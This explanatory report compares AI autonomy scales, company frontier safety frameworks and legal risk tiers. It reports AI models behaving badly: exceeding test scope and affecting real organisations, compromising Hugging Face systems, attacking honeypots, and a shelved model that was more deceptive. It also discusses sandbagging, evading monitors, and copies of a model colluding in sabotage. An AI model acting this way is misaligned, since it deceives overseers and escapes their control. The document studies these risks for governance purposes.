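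A certificate would help evaluators choose what to test. They could focus on long-term planning for an L4 or L5 agent, and check whether an L2 or L3 agent asks for feedback at the right times. It would also help developers combine agents, since a group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions indefinitely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also hope that certificates would improve AI companies' safety frameworks.

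The certificate wouldn't show how often the agent is right. An agent that always consults a pharmacist could earn an L3 certificate even if 40% of the doses it suggested were wrong.

The certificate does depend on another kind of reliability: how consistently the agent keeps to its role. If an L4 agent must get approval for every order but fails to do so once in 1,000 orders, the ward will have an unapproved order every two days. The hospital could prevent this without improving the agent if the pharmacy's software rejected any order that lacked a signature. Such a check would also be stronger evidence for an autonomy case than a long series of tests in which the agent happened to ask for approval.

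### Assisted evaluation

The outside body also needs a way to measure an agent's level. A capability test isn't enough, because a developer can change the level without changing what the model can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help the agent. The evaluator chooses a success threshold, *T*, and follows these steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it scores at least *T*, it is at L5.
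2. If it doesn't, run it again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, as at L4.
3. Keep increasing the user's involvement, through L3 and below, until the score reaches *T*.
4. Use a record of what the user did in the successful round to assign the level.

Suppose the ward agent gets 97% of test orders right alone, 99.4% when a pharmacist approves or rejects each order, and 99.95% when she also advises on difficult patients. If the required reliability *T* is 95%, the agent is at L5. If *T* is 99%, it is at L4, and if *T* is 99.9%, it is at L3. The agent is the same in all three cases, so its level changes only because *T* does. A better model could also move up a level without any change to the user's intended role. The levels therefore depend on reliability, although the scale was supposed to describe roles.

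The pharmacist affects the result too. The agent alone gets 3% of orders wrong. If the pharmacist catches and corrects 80% of these errors, 0.6% of orders are still wrong, which gives the 99.4% above. If a less careful pharmacist catches only half, 1.5% are still wrong and the score is 98.5%. With *T* at 99%, the agent would pass at L4 with the first pharmacist but not with the second.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe the evaluation as measuring how much involvement an agent *requests*, but the procedure finds how much it *needs* to reach *T*. An overconfident agent might need a lot of help and request none. The evaluation could then place it at L3, although on the ward it would continue without asking for help. This is a problem for certificates, which are meant to show that an agent won't exceed its level.

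Feng, McDonald and Zhang could reply that the test only helps people choose a level and doesn't change what the level means. L4 would still mean that the user approves actions. The test would show how much independence an agent can support on given tasks at a given standard, and the developer could always choose less. The evaluator would also set *T* independently of the scale, perhaps at 99.999% for rivaroxaban and 99% for docusate. *T* would then be the reliability required of the person and agent together, the scores would estimate the reliability they achieve, and the level would describe how the hospital chose to divide their roles as a result.

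This is a good reply if the evaluator reports *T* and the tasks along with the level. "L4 at 99% on routine orders" gives the role and the reliability separately, whereas "L4" alone could also describe an agent that earned the level at 70%. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a certificate tied to the agent's specifications and environment, but they don't mention including *T*.

Other researchers explicitly include reliability in their autonomy levels. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete from start to finish above a chosen success rate. Like METR's time horizons, this measures capability at a given success rate and doesn't specify a human role. *Data Agents* (2026) goes further in combining autonomy with reliability. At its L4, a data agent has "high autonomy and reliability" and works without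 supervision. The definition doesn't specify how much reliability L4 requires, and the scale has no obvious place for an unreliable agent that a careless company leaves unsupervised.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents for chemistry, suggests reporting other figures alongside an agent's autonomy level, including the share of consequential decisions at which a person must step in and how often the agent completes its cycle of work. These figures would show when two agents at the same level differ greatly in robustness or reliance on people.

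### Permission and capability at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues describe the levels on their permission scale by how much attention people must pay.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) | Capability (C1 to C5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for each task | Gives results when called |
| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act | Helps people make decisions |
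| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision | Completes tasks that people define |
| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve each step | Plans and completes open-ended work |
| 5 | "Mind off": people only set policies | Runs whole operations independently |

A reviewer first grades the agent's capability, which limits its autonomy, so a C3 agent can have at most A3 autonomy. The reviewer then asks whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, considers a lower autonomy level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

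Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below their ceilings. The first looks for gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and starts jobs to fill them. Its individual agents are at C3, but together they can break a goal like "find and fix data gaps" into steps, so the whole system is at C4. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. A3 is reasonable because people can check the results against the true data and reverse the repairs. The company could also switch the system to A2 without regrading its capability. People would then carry out the repairs.

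The second system helps oilfield engineers, who must review about 20,000 reports a year. It searches the reports and other records, reads technical drawings and recommends equipment sizes. It is at C3, but ExxonMobil runs it at A2, so it only gives advice. Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement, and nobody can undo a bad choice once the equipment is down the well.

These examples show why permission needs its own scale, but required reliability doesn't have one. Zheng and colleagues use ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires to answer the question "Is the risk acceptable?" and suggest that other companies use whatever process they already have. They don't give an error rate or a maximum error rate for either system. The developers did limit each agent in the first system to three or four steps of reasoning, because language models are less reliable over longer chains.

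Leaving the standard to a separate process makes sense in a large company, because an error rate that is acceptable for a sales forecast may be far too high for a gas well. But the process has to require an error rate, or the company could choose an autonomy level without knowing whether the agent is reliable enough for it.

The case for A2 in the oilfield also depends on how many errors the engineers catch. Zheng and colleagues reason that a failure there would be a flawed recommendation "that a human reviewer can catch". Yet they chose A2 partly because nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent source. Reviewers tend to defer more when outputs are hard to verify. The system's automatic checks, some of them based on physics, may do more to prevent errors than the engineers' review.

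A ceiling based on capability can't replace a reliability requirement. A simple dosing calculator that never gets an easy dose wrong would be at C1, with a ceiling of A1. An agent that plans elaborate treatments but often gets them wrong could be at C4, with a ceiling of A4. The ceiling correctly reflects that the calculator can't plan, but it doesn't measure how often either system makes mistakes.

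*ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, also separates capability from permission but requires evidence of performance. To move to a higher autonomy level, a robot needs more supervised hours and a lower rate of human intervention. This links authority to achieved reliability, although the intervention rate is a poor measure if supervisors aren't paying attention, as in the Tempe crash.

### Reach and reversibility

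An agent's freedom also depends on which tools it has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang call this *agency* and distinguish it from autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs calculations in the background all day, has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines Feng, McDonald and Zhang's autonomy levels with a second five-level scale for agency. At agency L1, an agent can only work with text it receives. At L2 it has safe internal tools, and at L3 it can read outside sources. At L4 it can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts, and at L5 it can make ones that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

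Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. Zheng and colleagues instead make it part of permission, since an A3 agent may act without approval if people can reverse what it does. Safin and Balta's approach makes it easier to see whether a change affects an agent's agency or its autonomy. If the hospital held the ward agent's orders as drafts until someone released them, the agent's agency would fall from L5 to L4. If the hospital let the agent submit final orders without a signature, the agent's autonomy would rise from L4 to L5.

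Reliability connects the two scales. When an agent works more independently, people have fewer chances to correct it, so Safin and Balta recommend limiting its agency to what it can handle reliably. They also note that a task that needs human approval with a weak model may be safe at autonomy L5 with a stronger one, if the error rate is low enough that people no longer need to correct the model. The formula for the ward uses the same reasoning, but Safin and Balta don't specify the error rate, and their diagram of suitable combinations is only qualitative.

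In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public agency used AI to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. The design included an option for an expert to approve every email. As the AI became more accurate, the expected number of misdirected documents fell below the level that justified checking them all, so the designers left this step out of the final system. An expert now sees only the documents that the AI classifies with low confidence. The agency considered accuracy before choosing the human role, but Safin and Balta don't report the accuracy or the cut-off.

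They class the emails as reversible, partly because recipients can notice a mistake. That classification fits a misdirected receipt, but less so an email that exposes someone's private information.

### Autonomy as part of a risk score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses autonomy as one input to an agent's risk tier. Its scheme, which is separate from the robotics one, maps Feng, McDonald and Zhang's autonomy levels L1 and L2 to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium and L5 to high. It also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, the sensitivity of its data, how many people it could harm and whether its actions are reversible. A score of 3 on any dimension, or an autonomy level of L5, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest tier, which calls for controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

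None of the twelve dimensions measures how often the agent is wrong. Patient records are regulated data, which score 3, so each of the three versions of the ward agent would be in Tier 3, whether it made one error in 100 orders or one in a million. Liu and colleagues put a typical decision-support system in Tier 3 because of its data, although it only gives advice and its average score is 1.42. An agent that sends meeting reminders without any user involvement would also be in Tier 3, because it is at L5.

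Liu and colleagues defend the single-score rule by arguing that many low-risk properties shouldn't cancel out one serious danger. This is reasonable for deciding which systems deserve a closer look, but it means that one score can change a system's tier. In their examples, they give agents that carry out payments and purchases a 1 for authority to act and put them in Tier 2. Under their rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would put such an agent in Tier 3.

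### What the levels encode

The table applies the same three questions to each scale.

| Scale | Who decides? | What can the system do? | How often must it be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, performance | No | Yes, compared with people | No rate |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Roughly | No, but capability unlocks levels | Only a general condition at Level 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Yes | Yes, in the same level | No |
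| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, as defined | Mostly | No | No |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, as measured by assisted evaluation | Yes | Partly | Yes, through *T* |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Yes | No | No |
| *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* | No | Yes | Yes, through a chosen success rate |
| *Data Agents* | Yes | Yes | "High" reliability at L4, but no rate |
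| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | Yes | No, but capability sets a ceiling | No, left to a risk questionnaire |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | No | Yes | No |
| Safin and Balta, autonomy | Mostly | No | No |
| Safin and Balta, agency | No | Its reach, and whether people can undo its actions | No |
| Liu and colleagues, risk tiers | Partly | Partly, through its access and authority | No |

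## Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

Autonomy scales grade an agent in a particular job, but the largest AI companies also grade models before they are given a job. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. That rating wouldn't determine whether the ward agent, if it ran on Astra, may place an order alone or how many doses it may get wrong. A hospital could still have a pharmacist sign every order.

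Readers can still mistake these ratings for levels of autonomy, because some of them describe what a model can do "without human intervention". Three documents are especially important: the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, though it promised in August 2026 to revise the framework.

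### From threat to safeguard

A company starts with a *threat model*, a specific way an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In one of its threat models, a terrorist with little training uses AI to make a known biological weapon.

The company then identifies the ability that would make this possible and uses it as the threshold. For the biological weapon, the threshold is the ability to give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if five conditions hold: the route to harm is plausible, tests can measure the ability, the harm would be severe, older tools couldn't already cause it, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

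Next, evaluators test whether a model has reached the threshold. They look for its best performance, so OpenAI uses the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model reaches the capability threshold.

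Testing for a model's best performance makes sense when the user is an attacker, because an attacker who can test each attempt with little effort needs only one success. For example, a model that writes a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 5% of its attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one in 100 independent attempts.

If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards. At OpenAI, a model rated "High" needs them before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then advises the company's leaders, who decide.

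### "Without human intervention" at OpenAI

OpenAI has two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a threat "without human intervention" |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal |
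| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an "assistant" | Is a superhuman research-scientist "agent", or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A higher capability level does not always require more autonomy, although the shift from "assistant" to "agent" and the phrase "without human intervention" suggest that it does. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in biology is to help an expert who stays in charge. In cybersecurity, a model that automates an entire attack may only be High, because Critical differs from High mainly in how well defended the targets are and how new the methods are.

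Where the phrase does appear, it describes what the model could do without people, and OpenAI may still require people to supervise it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

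If a monitor detects possible unauthorised activity by Astra, OpenAI's safeguards pause the task for users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, who may have to review the action before Astra continues. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops instead, but Astra remains classified as Critical in both cases.

The framework's first version had a single category called "Model Autonomy", which the second version split into three:

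- *AI self-improvement* is the ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the system itself.
- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation* is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

Of the three capabilities, only self-improvement has High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI considered it a distinct danger that needed its own tests, and thought the threat models for the other two weren't mature enough. A model could be excellent at research but unable to keep itself running on a stolen server. A single autonomy score would have hidden that difference, which matters for choosing safeguards.

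If a model has long-range autonomy and is also rated High or Critical in one of the three areas, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on safeguards against *misalignment*, the risk that the model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. For example, a model good at both hacking and long independent projects might get past the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control all the model's other risks.

### One approval or none

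Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who define five autonomy levels by the user's role, object to thresholds that apply only when no person is involved. They argue that an agent that needs one approval may be as risky as an agent that needs none. Read literally, "without human intervention" would exclude a model that needs someone to click "approve" once but otherwise attacks a power grid on its own.

The objection is especially strong for misuse. On the ward, the pharmacist's approval makes the agent safer because she wants the patient to get the right dose. In a cyberattack, the attacker approves the action. If each attack takes him a minute, he can approve 480 in an eight-hour day.

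OpenAI could answer that its thresholds measure a model's potential before anyone assigns it a role. On this view, human intervention matters because it can supply skill or labour the model lacks. If an expert has to spend two days repairing each exploit, only groups with such experts can use the model, and only slowly. Clicking to approve an action needs no skill and hardly slows anyone down, so it shouldn't lower the model's rating.

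That is a good defence of the idea, but the wording should be clearer. OpenAI came closer in its announcement about Astra, which described the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person to click once would meet that description. It could also meet the other cybersecurity condition, which requires only that the model work from a high-level goal.

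The defence doesn't cover every threshold, though, because some depend on how people have used a model or what they have allowed it to do.

### Used to accelerate, or able to automate

Google has two "critical capability levels" for AI research. A model reaches the first if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", making AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it "can fully automate" the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

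The first level depends on how a model is used, while the second depends on what it can do. If Google built a model that could replace any of these teams but never used it, the model would reach the second level but not the first. A much weaker model could reach the first level if thousands of engineers used it well. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into people's workflows, rather than from a model alone.

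Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for full automation. These levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft or alteration. Google recommends weaker security for acceleration partly because a thief who took only the model's weights would not get the workflows that made it so useful.

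A threshold based on use lets the company watch its own progress instead of relying only on tests. Google reasons that its own experience is a fair guide because outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. But the acceleration has already happened when the model reaches the threshold, so the company needs the earlier alert threshold to have any time to prepare.

Google also has a lower level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. This threshold depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on the model. If Google's tests became less informative, Google might be unable to rule out the danger for a model it had previously considered safe.

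For a model at this level, Google may accept the remaining risk if the safeguards are good enough or if the model is very unlikely to have the necessary *propensities*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. For example, a model may be able to deceive its supervisors but almost never do so. Propensity is closer to reliability than to capability, but the framework sets no maximum rate of deception.

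### Reliance, access and ability at Anthropic

Anthropic's table of thresholds has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and its row on misaligned AI combines capability and usage. The row covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for independent, goal-directed work and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

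Only the last of the three ingredients is an ability. Suppose Anthropic used the same model to write marketing copy and to write the code that trains its next model. The marketing system would be below the threshold because it has no access to anything important. The coding system could be above it, since it might influence how its successor behaves or tamper with the evidence of its safety. Anthropic could bring the coding system below the threshold by removing its access, without changing the model.

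Reliance is closer to effective authority than access is, because access is a matter of permission. If a reviewer has only nine seconds per order, an autonomy scale would still classify her agent as needing approval, but a measure of reliance would show that it decided most doses by itself. Most autonomy scales leave reliance out, but Anthropic doesn't define "highly relied on", so it is unclear how much reliance is enough.

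The row therefore mixes role allocation with capability. This makes sense for misalignment, because a model capable of sabotage also needs the opportunity. But a reader who learns only that a system has crossed the threshold can't tell whether it did so because of its abilities or its access. Anthropic reduces this problem by describing the models' capabilities, their propensities and its own monitoring separately in regular risk reports.

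Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a similar split. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, a ninefold gain in total. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

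The second condition depends on much more than the model. If AI doubled the researchers' contribution while a chip shortage slowed everything else, overall progress might not speed up. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because the trend might then continue rather than accelerate. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

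Outside reviewers have also struggled to determine whether models have crossed these thresholds. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In June, METR (2026) had concluded that the Claude Mythos 5 model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks. Reliability matters here because a model that could finish such a project only on its best attempt couldn't replace a research team. Thresholds for full automation therefore require some reliability, but none of the three frameworks specifies how much.

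### How Anthropic gave up its levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, looked much more like a single scale. It used "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, for both models and safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean either a model that was dangerous in certain ways or the protections that such a model needed. This made the label ambiguous when a company had a dangerous model but had not yet protected it.

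In the second version, released in October 2024, "ASL" now referred only to groups of safeguards, and "capability thresholds" determined when Anthropic had to apply them. This also let Anthropic respond differently to different abilities. The company had previously treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. It now decided that the ability didn't require ASL-3 protections at the level first considered, and made it a "checkpoint" for further testing.

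In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, or the reverse.

Two months later, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its reasons show why one set of protections didn't fit both weapons and automated research. For weapons, it worried more about large numbers of users getting past the safeguards than about theft by a few employees. For automated research, it worried mostly that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which stronger security for the weights would do little to prevent.

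By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out and the judgment more subjective than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

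Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Anthropic kept the ASL labels for existing protections but stopped using the labels to specify what future models would need, because fixed lists of controls were "overly rigid". A developer whose model crosses a threshold should instead make a strong argument, much like a safety case, that the risk is low.

Requiring a "strong" argument is more accurate than using a ladder of levels, since an argument can address a model's particular abilities and uses, but it is also harder to enforce. An auditor can check whether a company requires two people to approve access to its model weights, but will find it much harder to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would like third parties to decide.

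The problems with levels were only part of the reason for the rewrite. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to meet its full recommendations regardless of what competitors do, because it thinks that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. The history is good evidence that using one label for both models and safeguards caused trouble, but weaker evidence that arguments will protect people better than the old lists did.

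### Reliable safeguards against misuse

None of these thresholds includes a maximum error rate for the model. This is reasonable for misuse, where the reliability of the safeguards matters instead. Unlike a ward agent, which becomes safer as it becomes more reliable, a model that helps with attacks becomes more dangerous.

Suppose people make *a* serious attempts a year to use a model for an attack. The safeguards miss a share *m* of them, and the model's help leads to a successful attack in a share *s* of the missed attempts. If society will tolerate at most *r* attacks a year, then *ams* ≤ *r*, and therefore

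*m* ≤ *r*/(*as*)

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and the limit is one successful attack per century, a model whose help works one time in 100 needs safeguards that miss at most one attempt in 1,000. If a better model's help works one time in ten, its safeguards can miss at most one attempt in 10,000. A more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards, even though it makes errors less often.

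OpenAI's framework allows for such a requirement. The company is supposed to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must meet. The framework doesn't set the numbers, and its overall standard is only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google similarly requires risk to be at an "acceptable level" and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

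In OpenAI's tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a refusal rate above 90% isn't enough by itself. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, Astra would help at least once 59% of the time, and Sol more than 99% of the time, though real attempts aren't independent. Refusals are only the first layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous exchanges, and investigates suspicious accounts.

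Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The weaker protection had increased the risk even though the models' capabilities hadn't changed.

The tolerated risk can also change with what other developers release. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must make the change public, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google also considers what other public models can do. The reasoning is that an attacker would use the least protected model anyway. Two models with the same rating may therefore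 have to meet different standards if their companies release them at different times.

### When the model is the danger

Unlike harm from misuse, harm from misalignment comes from the model's own actions, so the model's reliability matters directly. Until recently, companies paid less attention to misalignment than to misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic's policy had so far taken effect mainly to address misuse by people.

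OpenAI lists safeguards against a misaligned model separately from those against malicious users. A safety argument can rest on any of several claims, and these correspond closely to the notions that a single scale would mix:

- The model can't carry out harmful tasks by itself (capability).
- It consistently follows human values or instructions (reliability).
- People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions (catch rate).
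- It lacks the permissions or connections it would need to do harm (role allocation).

The framework distinguishes authority from reliability in its list of safeguards rather than in its High and Critical levels.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate in this setup is probably between about 11% and 35%. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models.

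OpenAI had a similar incident in which its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test with "honeypots", bait meant to tempt a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

### The Astra decisions

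OpenAI's decisions about Astra depended on both kinds of evidence. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards. In practice, OpenAI halted only part of its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a type of training based on rewards, for the company's latest models. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until late August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

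The new controls include monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. Unlike the ward agent's veto version, OpenAI's rule calls for a pause when staff are unsure, although a person still has to stop the model.

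On September 1, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Later that month, it shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

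A capability threshold couldn't have separated Astra from its successor. OpenAI was willing to release Astra, which was at the highest level on its scale, but was unwilling to release the successor because of how it behaved. The decision about the successor concerned how reliably it kept to its role, and the framework has no levels for that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives this reliability more prominence, with alignment tests and close monitoring when the company uses a model internally, before protections against misuse are added at release.

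### Failures that may be deliberate or hidden

A maximum rate of misbehaviour would be a natural addition to the frameworks, like the hospital's maximum rate of wrong doses, but it might be hard to verify with the usual statistics. These assume that a system fails about as often in tests as in use, which might not be true of a misaligned model.

Suppose one model sabotages its work at random, once in every 10,000 tasks. Another does so only when it is writing code to train its successor and detects no monitoring, which happens once in a million tasks. A test of 30,000 tasks would catch the first model with 95% probability. It would almost certainly miss the second, and would always miss it if the model could recognise tests. The second model fails 100 times less often, but its failures are the ones that could lead to a catastrophe.

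Failures may also be correlated, because copies of a model share the same training. If one copy would sabotage a certain kind of project, the others probably would too, so a second copy assigned to check the first might approve the sabotage. A human reviewer might not do much better, because a model evading detection would choose the errors the reviewer was least likely to notice.

Capability thresholds depend on measuring a model's best performance. A model could therefore be rated below a threshold it has actually crossed by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. OpenAI plans to respond by finding testing methods that overcome sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

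Good results on alignment tests are also hard to interpret because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, training may have made models behave better or just taught them to do well on the tests. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. So although Astra's clean record with the honeypots is encouraging, and much better than Sol's, it can't establish how Astra would behave in a situation nobody thought to test.

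### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic tries to deal with hidden failures with an argument instead of a single rate. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed. Others are that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably keep most of the misalignment that might remain from causing a catastrophe.

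Four lines of evidence support the claim about undetected misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of these support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are largely independent. But a model good at recognising tests could weaken more than one of them at once, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

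METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and the alignment training, and judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

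METR's review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company checked it.

Anthropic's policy allows an early safety argument to rely on the limits of what models can do, but the company expects to need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out, which may happen soon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of research ability have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. METR had a similar problem in June, when it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and still couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

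## Risk tiers in law and regulation

Governments also sort AI systems into tiers. AI companies write their own capability thresholds and can revise them, but companies and public bodies can't change the duties attached to legal tiers themselves. Legal tiers usually depend on what people use a system for, so the human role matters more than in the companies' frameworks. A system's role can determine its tier in the European Union, while Canada uses the tier to set the human role. An international scheme for medical software combines the software's role with the severity of the patient's condition.

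### Leaving the EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, places strict duties on a "high-risk" class, requires some other systems to be transparent, and leaves the rest largely alone.

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first covers AI in products, including many medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas that include employment, education, policing and public benefits.

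Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and the purpose is what puts it in the class. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if its own task is small enough to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group or finding duplicate files.
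- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision. It may not produce a substantially different result.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It may not replace or influence the teacher's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents or finding the relevant legal provisions.

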